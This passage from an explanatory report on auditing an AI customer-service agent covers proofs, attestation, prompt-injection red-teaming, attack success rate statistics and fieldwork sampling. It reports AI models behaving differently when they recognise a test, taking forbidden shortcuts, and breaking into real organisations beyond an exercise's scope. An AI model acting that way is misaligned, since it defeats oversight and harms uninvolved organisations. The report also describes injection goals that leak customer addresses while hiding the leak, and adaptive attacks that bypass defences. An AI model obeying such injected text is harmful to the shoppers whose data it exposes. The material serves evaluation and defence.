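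*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype of this kind that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial showed that the method can work. It put nothing valuable at risk, because it used a public model and public questions in place of secret ones.

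Both sides still have to read the shared program carefully, because if it released the model's full answers, the developer might work out the questions, and a dishonest evaluator could write "tests" that copied parts of the weights into the results. The secrecy also makes strange results harder to investigate. An evaluator who sees only a score of 40% can't tell whether the model failed the tests or the program cut off the model's answers.

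*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the hardware remains a weak point. An evaluator might accept that risk for a set of test questions, but a developer has more to lose because a physical attack could expose its model's weights. Brundage and colleagues say their two highest assurance levels, which would need much stronger technical checks, are not yet feasible.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's replies

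A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs or trusting a chip maker. The customer-service vendor would first publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It would then prove that running the model with those weights on the customer's message produces a given reply.

The vendor's software turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations over whole numbers. The checker tests combinations of these equations at random points. If any step is false, the equations almost certainly fail the test. The checker needs far less computation than it takes to run the model, although the vendor needs far more.

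In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a system called zkLLM that could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. In 2025, zkGPT reduced the proving time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. The largest commercial models are many times bigger than either of these models.

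If the agent used a 13-billion-parameter model and sent 10,000 replies a day, proving every reply at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 processor-hours a day. That is the full-time work of about 104 processors, or $5,000 a day at a rental price of $2 an hour. The auditor could instead choose replies at random afterwards and ask for proofs of only those. If a tenth of the replies came from another model, the chance of finding at least one among 44 would be

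1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99

and the 44 proofs would cost about $22. The auditor has to get the replies from the shops, because the vendor could otherwise leave out the ones it can't prove.

The proof covers a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, so the vendor has to serve that version or show that the difference doesn't matter. The vendor also has to commit in advance to the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. Otherwise, the proof shows only that the model could have given this reply.

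These proofs would give the shop strong evidence for the identity claim, but none for the other two. A model that leaks an address after a prompt injection has still calculated its reply correctly, so the vendor could produce a valid proof for that reply.

### Machine-checked proofs of code

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory. Unlike an ordinary test, which tries some inputs, a proof covers every input the statement allows. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so their mistakes do no harm.

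Until recently, such proofs took too much expert time for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years for CompCert, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, and about 20 for seL4, the core of an operating system.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, its language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to make software crash by feeding it random inputs through small test programs. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs exit normally on any input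 under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

No amount of testing could establish this, since there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. The checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

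An auditor still has to read the statement that Claude proved and the assumptions behind it. The proofs apply to compiled code for RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, so the vendor probably runs a different compiled version of the same library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 Linux program. Proofs about compiled code are harder on x86, but they remove the need to trust the compiler. The auditor can also fingerprint the exact file that the proof covers and use remote attestation to show that the vendor runs it.

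A proof that a library never crashes does not show that it gives the right answer. All 239 no-crash proofs would hold for a program that returns the wrong customer's order without crashing. OpenNET reports that Claude proved something stronger about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library: that it follows its published specification. The vendor would need a proof of that kind for the separation claim.

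The vendor could, for instance, prove that the program querying the order database always takes the customer number from the login system and never from the model. For the injection claim, it could prove that a filter removes every URL that isn't on an approved list, which would rule out the data-leaking link. But the agent could still put a customer's address into the text of a reply or the reason for a refund. Nobody knows how to define mathematically every way that ordinary language can reveal information, so the vendor has to test the model's behaviour by attacking it.

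## Testing the claim by attack

Testers check the injection claim by writing hostile messages, attachments and order notes and watching whether the agent leaks a shopper's data. One leak refutes the claim, but many failed attacks support it only to the extent that the testers resemble the attackers the vendor must defend against.

### Choosing goals and judging success

Testers need goals precise enough to settle whether an attack worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios. Each scenario specified an ordinary task for the agent, where the attacker's text would appear, the harmful action the attacker wanted, and the criteria for success. For the customer-service agent, the task might be to answer a question about a late parcel. The attacker's text might appear in an order note,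 and the harmful action might be to send a reply with a link that contains the customer's address. The auditor needs at least one goal for every route by which information can leave the system, including links, the wording of replies, refund reasons and tool calls.

Most of the competition's scenarios also required concealment: the agent's final message could not give the user any hint of what had happened. The auditor should include goals like this because shoppers can't report leaks they don't notice.

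Software can judge whether many attacks succeeded. If testers give a test customer an invented address that appears nowhere else, a program can search every outgoing message for it. The program would miss the address if the agent translated it or spelled it backwards, so testers often add a language model as a second judge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that such judges are unreliable because hostile text can fool them too, and report checking their own successful attacks by hand.

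### Automated suites, red teams and penetration tests

An automated suite replays a stored list of attacks. It costs little to run, so the vendor can repeat it after every change to check whether the new version is weaker. But stored attacks soon lose their value. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that their scores were too high to reveal much. OpenAI responded by training a model to invent new attacks.

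A red team is a group of people who play the attacker. They can notice something odd in one reply and build the next attack on it, but they are slow and expensive. A penetration test instead targets the servers, accounts and connected software around the model. Testing the injection claim requires all of these methods. AIUC-1's quarterly simulations would cover part of that testing.

### What to fix before testing

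Before the first attack, the vendor and the testers should write down the model version, its standing instructions, its tools and their permissions, which safeguards are on, and how many attempts the testers get per goal. Published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models show how much these details matter. VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | What the agent was doing | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attacks succeeded |
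|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | On | 2.09% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise Opus 4.6 as having an attack success rate of 0% or 78.6%. The newer Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable than its predecessor in coding tasks, but the attackers may have improved between the two tests. A buyer can compare two versions only if both faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

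None of these figures describes the customer-service agent, which has its own instructions, tools and filters. The auditor therefore has to test the vendor's whole product, with the same permissions it has in live use. If the testers' copy can't issue refunds, for example, they can't test for refund fraud.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the competition, participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded with 8,648. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

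A model can also have a low attack success rate per attempt and still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, 0.5%, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. An attacker needs only one scenario that works, so the auditor should report both figures. If attacks on the vendor's agent succeeded 0.5% of the time, the repair would depend on whether those successes were spread over every goal or concentrated in order notes.

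### When every attack fails

If each independent attempt has the same chance *p* of success, *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When the testers see only failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 5,000 failed attempts, the bound is 0.06%. The true rate may be lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 0.06%. At that rate, the probability that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.05², or 0.25%, so an attacker who makes that many has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can send 10,000 messages in an afternoon unless the vendor limits how many it accepts.

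Real attempts are rarely independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have reached about 99% within 100. Some goals were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts kept failing on the hard ones. When attempts are not independent, zero successes is also weaker evidence that a system is secure. Testers who send one message 5,000 times without success learn almost nothing about whether a different message would work.

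The larger problem is that the bound covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried. A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how badly forgetting this can mislead a reader. Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluation of Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking the user about each step. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the evaluators ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%.

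The formula gives an upper bound of 0.4% for 720 independent runs. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to have the same result, 72 is a fairer value for *n*, and the bound rises to about 4%. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that succeeded in three of five runs, and two variants that succeeded in three and four of five.

These results are compatible because the evaluators measured how often their own attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for one they hadn't tried. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he considered his results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Anthropic told him that the feature was working as designed and described auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier. That description is reasonable, but a buyer who had seen only "0.00%" would have expected stronger protection.

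No formula can correct for attacks nobody thought of. The auditor can reduce the problem by using several teams with different methods, and by stating which kinds of attack the bound covers. For instance, the bound doesn't cover a backdoor in the model files if the testers don't know its trigger.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get forbidden content). The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

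The researchers kept each defence's original test roughly the same but replaced the attacker. They chose whichever of their attack methods seemed most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
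| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three; 71% for PIGuard |
| A secret check on the model | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case bypassed; 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers ran the benchmark's own attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate was as low as 1%. Stronger attacks succeeded more often against the same models and defences, so the low rates were due to weak attacks.

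The adaptive attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence score for whether a message was hostile. The high success rates therefore show that a determined attacker can get through, but they don't measure how often an ordinary one will. The advantages weren't always necessary, though, since the attack on MELON still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

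On selected defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attempt each problem, but it is still a good reason not to rely on software alone. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of any defence, and they conclude that failing to break a defence, even after trying hard, never proves it robust.

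An auditor should therefore give little weight to a vendor's own figure until the vendor explains who produced the attacks and what they knew. The vendor should give the red team the system's standing instructions, filter settings and list of tools. Real attackers may get these from a former employee or by patient guessing, though some vendors will object that attackers don't have them. Filters can remain part of the system because they block unsophisticated attacks with little effort, but the vendor shouldn't rely on them to support the injection claim.

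### How current models perform

Models have become much harder to hijack since that study. Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes and 464 participants. All 13 models were vulnerable, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as shopping and finance systems, a group that includes the customer-service agent, did worst on average, at 4.82%.

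The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve with a single message. But they couldn't adapt an attack over several turns, which any shopper can do.

Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that broke the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model's resistance to attacks collected from weak models is therefore little evidence that it is secure, and the auditor should ask where the vendor's suite of attacks came from.

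Gray Swan, the AI security company that ran the competition, also worked with Anthropic and the British and American AI institutes on a test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. TechFeed reports that this test replaced an older one on which Claude models had reached nearly perfect scores. On the new test, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 5.5%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also reports that Anthropic considers Opus 5 nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software, and that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of browser tasks, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such tasks, by the zero-failure formula.

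OpenAI published figures for its GPT-6 Sol in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's score against direct attacks as 99.99%. Indirect injection, where the hostile text arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email, is harder to defend against. A score of 97.13% would mean that about one such attack in 35 succeeded. PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, reports in *FrontierBreach* that attacks in its benchmark succeeded against frontier models from every provider.

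Despite this progress, an auditor can't apply these scores to the customer-service agent, because the vendor fine-tuned an open-weight model and the fine-tuning may have weakened whatever resistance the original had. Public competitions are still a useful source of new attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of its competition through August 2026, and several AI companies are now sponsoring a three-week bug bounty on agents as customers use them. A vendor that entered its agent in such a contest would face many more attackers than it could afford to hire.

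### Models that recognise a test

All of this evidence relies on the model behaving the same way under test as in service. Anthropic's recent system cards give reasons to doubt that. In its automated audits, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

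A small experiment on the related model Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

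Both findings are about a model's own conduct, whereas prompt injection depends on whether somebody else's text misleads the model. A model can't choose to resist an instruction it hasn't recognised as hostile. But a model that suspects a test may read an order note more warily, so the test would overstate its resistance. Suppose the agent recognised 43% of the 5,000 attempts as tests and resisted those only for that reason. The auditor would have 2,850 informative attempts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.06% to about 0.11%. If that were true of all 5,000, the auditor would have no evidence about ordinary use.

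The auditor can run the same attacks with and without a line that announces a test, as peralice did. A large difference in the results is a clear warning, but a small one is only weak reassurance because the model may have recognised the test both times. A better approach is to make the test hard to recognise. Testers can attack the live service through ordinary accounts, using invented customers whose orders look like everyone else's and avoiding names such as "Test User 1". Limits on what the agent can reach also help, since a database rule works the same way whether or not the model recognises the test.

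### Attacking the systems around the model

A penetration tester might start with an ordinary shopper's account and try to reach the conversation logs, the search index or the controls for the agent's instructions. An attacker who reached those controls could edit the instructions directly, without needing prompt injection. Giving the tester an engineer's password is also useful, because it shows how much an attacker could reach by stealing one.

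Companies often separate penetration testing from attacks on the model. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses, covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what the model writes. A vendor that passes a penetration test may therefore have no evidence that its system resists prompt injection, so a buyer should ask for reports on both kinds of testing.

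The testers and the vendor agree on rules of engagement before testing starts. Under Anthropic's bounty rules of 7 May 2026, for example, researchers may exploit a weakness only as far as needed to prove that it exists. They may not keep any data, attack other people's accounts, deceive staff or disrupt the service, and they must report any data they see by accident. In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against them, but it alone decides whether they acted in good faith.

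Such rules protect customers, but they also exclude common criminal methods, such as tricking an employee over the phone. The vendor can commission a separate, more tightly supervised exercise to test those. The vendor's own rules should also name the systems and dates, require invented customer data where possible, and give an emergency contact on each side. The cloud company and the shops should consent to any test that touches their systems.

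The rules have to constrain software as well as people. PBS reported that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations after being told to break into a machine in a fictional exercise, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company then required outside testers to commit to new practices, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape the test, ends the task and alerts a person, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. An auditor who uses an AI agent for penetration testing should have a similar barrier, because a written scope won't stop an agent that ignores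 or misreads it.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) draws on a draft report by Cathedral that the Washington Post reviewed. The agents exploited weaknesses in business software made by other companies, and in less than 12 hours they found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

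Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it differently. It said the researchers had spent several days failing to break into its own software before reaching a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details and some basic account records, but no source code, model weights or conversations with Claude. According to 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

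Each side also criticised the other's conduct. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, broken some of the bounty's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought that the problem was real and common among companies that connect outside software to their systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

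The case shows what a narrowly scoped test can miss. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes third-party systems, including those of its service providers. A tester who respected that boundary would probably have reported, correctly it seems, that Anthropic's own software held up, but would have missed the way in. The customer-service vendor could have the same gap if, say, an outside ticketing tool can read its customers' orders.

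But an intrusion beyond the agreed scope makes poor audit evidence, even if the weakness is real. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much data Cathedral's agents read, because the companies never agreed on a record of the work. The agents may also have exposed people who hadn't consented, such as employees whose salaries they could see. During the intrusion, Anthropic's staff had to treat the activity as a possible theft. And without authorisation, a tester may be committing a crime, so the next one who finds such a weakness may not report it.

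The vendor can get most of the benefit legally by listing every outside tool that can reach customer data. If a tool's maker consents, testers can attack the tool directly. If the maker refuses, the vendor can give testers the same access the tool has and have them work out what a thief could do with it. This tests the vendor's side of the connection without touching anyone else's system.

### When to stop and what to record

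In the competition, successful attacks on every model, including the strongest, rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so testers never reached a point where new attacks became hard to find and they might hope to stop. A day with few successes wouldn't have meant that the weaknesses had run out.

The vendor and the auditor should agree beforehand on the amount of work, for example two skilled testers for 80 hours, and base it on the attacker named in the claim. They should divide the time between goals, or the testers may spend all of it on the easiest one. Even if a leak refutes the claim on the first morning, the testers should continue, because the vendor needs to know whether there are other weaknesses.

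After a repair, the 5,000 failed attempts on the old version don't count toward the new one. The testers need to try fresh attacks as well as the old ones, because the vendor may have blocked only the exact wording the testers found.

Each time the agent fails, the testers should record the full text of the attack, the model version, its settings, every tool call and the final reply. Anthropic's disclosure policy also lists the severity, the location, the steps to reproduce the problem and its possible effects. The testers should also record unsuccessful attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate. The exact attacks should go in a restricted annex available to the vendor and the auditor but not to readers of the public report.

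Testers should repeat each successful attack and record how often it works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that works half the time will fail a single retest half the time, so a vendor that tries it once and sees it fail hasn't shown that the problem is gone. Five failures in a row are stronger evidence, because such an attack has only about a 3% chance of producing them.

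## The auditor's own work: access, sampling and judgement

By this stage the auditor has software readings and attack results, but a person still has to answer some questions about the customer-service agent. A log can show that a manager approved a change to the agent's permissions, but not whether she understood the change. To find out, the auditor does fieldwork, which means interviewing staff, reading records, watching people work and repeating some of that work.

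### Planning by risk

Auditors have limited time, so they spend most of it where the claim could be false without anyone noticing. For the separation claim, the order database needs only a few hours, because software reads its access rule every night and the auditor can rerun the query. The search index needs days, because it holds past conversations from every customer and the software checks only whether its customer filter is on.

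*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommends a similar approach inside frontier companies. Evaluators would design their work to verify or falsify the developer's claims, which would give them a reason to leave out material that is easy to examine but irrelevant to those claims.

The auditor should also ask for a list of every version of the agent before choosing which to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an audit covers a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. For example, the vendor might have built a special version for its largest shop that stores earlier chats. An audit of the standard version would miss that memory, which could expose one customer's data to another.

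### Access that protects secrets

The auditor needs to see code, permissions, change records and conversations, and to speak with the people who produced them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can often explain in five minutes which of 40 databases the agent uses.

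Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give auditors access. An auditor's laptop adds another target for theft, and an auditor who also works for a rival may unintentionally carry ideas between the two companies. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive.

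Other industries have dealt with most of these worries, and Brundage and colleagues list the methods they used. The company can have auditors read sensitive files on its premises, or lend them secured computers that it monitors. It can put the files in a "clean room", an isolated digital workspace, as companies do in merger negotiations. It can also split the audit so that no auditor sees everything. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks, and professional bodies can punish them.

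Anthropic already uses some of these methods. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company that monitors an auditor's computer can see what the auditor reads and may guess the next question. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. When auditors read documents, someone outside the audited team could hold the monitoring records and open them only if a leak is suspected.

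The customer-service vendor mostly has to protect its customers' privacy. It could replace names and addresses in the conversations before the auditor reads them, but if it replaces every address with "ADDRESS", the auditor can't see that an address belongs to the wrong person. The vendor should instead give each customer a consistent false name and address, so that the auditor can still see a leak between two customers.

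Working inside a company can also make auditors less willing to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which is meant to limit this danger. Its conditions include access equal to that of highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, direct contact with the board and protection from retaliation. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The exception for intellectual property is wide, because a developer could describe much of its evidence that way.

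### Asking, reading, watching and repeating

Auditors usually begin by asking people questions, a method called inquiry. The answers tell them where to look, and are sometimes the only source of evidence, for example about why the vendor rejected a safer design. But people forget, guess and protect themselves. In a May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

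In an inspection, the auditor reads the code, contracts, tickets and logs directly. Inspection can check automatic evidence, for example when the auditor reads the rule that determines when a dashboard shows green. It replaces automatic evidence where no software collects any, for example when the auditor reads the code that sets the customer number for each session.

Observation means watching somebody do the work. An auditor could sit beside the engineer who handles access requests and see whether she checks what each person needs. This lets the auditor see judgement that can't be assessed by reading a system's configuration, but only for one afternoon, and people tend to be careful when an auditor is watching.

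Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI company employee, although the effects were small on average. This is another reason to test the agent through an ordinary shopper's account.

Re-performance, in which the auditor independently repeats the work, is usually the strongest check on automatic evidence. The auditor can rerun the database query, or take the list of accounts with access to the logs, decide which accounts need that access, and compare the result with the managers' last review. If the managers kept 30 accounts and the auditor can justify only 18, the quarterly review isn't working, even though the compliance software recorded it as complete.

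The same method works on a developer's own test results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of frontier AI developers, advises repeating results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The assessor needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and should expect results to differ somewhat because the model's answers vary. Repeating a test can expose errors in how the developer ran it, but can't show that it measured the right thing. If the vendor tested separation by asking the agent only polite questions, an auditor who repeats the test will get the same reassuring result without learning whether the separation withstands an attack. The Forum therefore describes a separate review of the method.

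### Why management's word is the weakest evidence

At the end of fieldwork, auditors normally ask managers to sign a letter confirming, for instance, that they have disclosed every known leak. The letter is the weakest kind of evidence because the people who sign it have an interest in the outcome, and nobody can recheck it. Managers can also be honest and still be wrong, since they don't know everything their engineers and AI agents do.

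The letter is still worth having, because no search of the records can prove that the vendor has disclosed every leak, and managers who sign a false statement can't later claim they weren't asked. A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature. Under international auditing standards, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts if its managers won't confirm that they have provided all relevant information.

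*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an unusual rule that Apollo Research has accepted for its work at OpenAI. Apollo may publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing an engineer's mistaken remark. But when an employee reports a problem that left no record, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to attest to them. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

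### Carnegie Mellon's framework

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have built a more systematic method for the interviews and the reading. One matrix lists who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, and an interview protocol gives questions for each of those people. A second matrix is used to grade the process and its results against good practice. A template sets out the final report, including recommendations for improvement.

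The matrix of responsibilities would help the customer-service vendor's auditor, because a gap between two teams' responsibilities can itself be a weakness. The database team and the application team might each assume that the other checks the customer number. An auditor who interviewed only one team would hear that the check is done and could miss the gap.

The researchers applied the framework to two systems already in use, one that tagged business documents at a large private firm and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They learned that the method must be flexible and that the timing of the assessment matters.

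These tests are a reasonable start, but the researchers applied their own method, and the experts judged how usable it seemed without running an assessment themselves. Nobody has yet shown that other assessors would reach the same grades, or that the framework finds more problems than an experienced auditor would without it. The framework was not designed around an attacker, so the vendor's auditor would have to add questions about hostile messages and stolen passwords. A certification body working under ISO/IEC 42006 would also have to leave specific solutions out of its recommendations.

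### Sampling the year's access changes

The separation claim depends partly on which people and programs have permission to read customers' data. Suppose the vendor changed those permissions 1,200 times in the year to 31 August. The auditor looks at the whole year's changes, although the claim starts on 1 March, because a program that wrongly gained access in November may still have had it in March.

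Software can confirm that each change has an approval on file. To learn whether the changes were justified, the auditor has to read the requests and compare them with the permissions granted. Reading all 1,200 would take weeks, so the auditor draws a random sample. The sample should come from the database's own log of changes, because a change that nobody requested won't appear in the ticket system.

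If the auditor reads 25 changes and finds nothing wrong, the formula for attacks that all fail applies here too:

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

At 95% confidence, up to 11% of the year's changes, or about 135, could still be faulty. A sample of 60 with no faulty changes lowers the bound to about 5%, or 58 changes.

When the auditor finds one faulty change, the bound becomes the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* would contain no more than one faulty change only 5% of the time:

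(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

| Changes sampled | None faulty | One faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Up to 11.3% | Up to 17.6% |
| 60 | Up to 4.9% | Up to 7.7% |

An auditor who needs a bound of 5% on the rate of faulty changes might read more changes after finding an exception. A sample of 93 with only one exception would normally be enough. But an auditor who stops at 60 if there are no exceptions, and continues to 93 after one, gives a poor control two chances to pass. If exactly 5% of the changes are faulty, the control will pass about 7% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The auditor should choose the stopping rule before drawing the sample and allow for the extra chance of passing.

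The type of exception often matters more than the percentage. A missing date on an approval form may be trivial. But suppose the faulty change gave the customer-service agent access to a table of every shopper's orders, and the AI coding agent that requested the change also approved it. The auditor should then look up every change the coding agent made and search the logs for any use of the table. If a shopper could have obtained someone else's order through the chat window, the claim is false, even if the other 59 changes had no faults.

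When a sample turns up an exception, the vendor will probably call it a one-off. International auditing standards let an auditor accept that explanation only in extremely rare cases, and only with a high degree of certainty that it is correct. The auditor shouldn't simply replace the item that failed with another.

Random samples measure how often a control fails, but they often miss a single dangerous failure. A sample of 60 has a 5% chance of including a given one of the 1,200 changes. The auditor should therefore read every change that affected the agent's own account or the search index, perhaps 40 of them, and sample from the rest. A language model could also read all 1,200 requests and flag the odd ones. The auditor would still need a random sample of the changes the model didn't flag, to find out what it missed.

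### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the compliance software's nightly records show that the search index's customer filter was always on, but an engineer remembers switching it off one afternoon in July to fix slow searches. Both can be right, because the software checks the filter at two in the morning. The auditor needs a third source, such as the index's search log, and should check it for results that mixed two customers' conversations. If the July log is missing, it remains unresolved whether the filter was off that afternoon.

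An auditor can't settle a conflict in the evidence by counting the sources on each side, because the sources may not be independent. A dashboard, a screenshot of the dashboard and a manager's letter count as one piece of evidence if they all rest on the same nightly reading.

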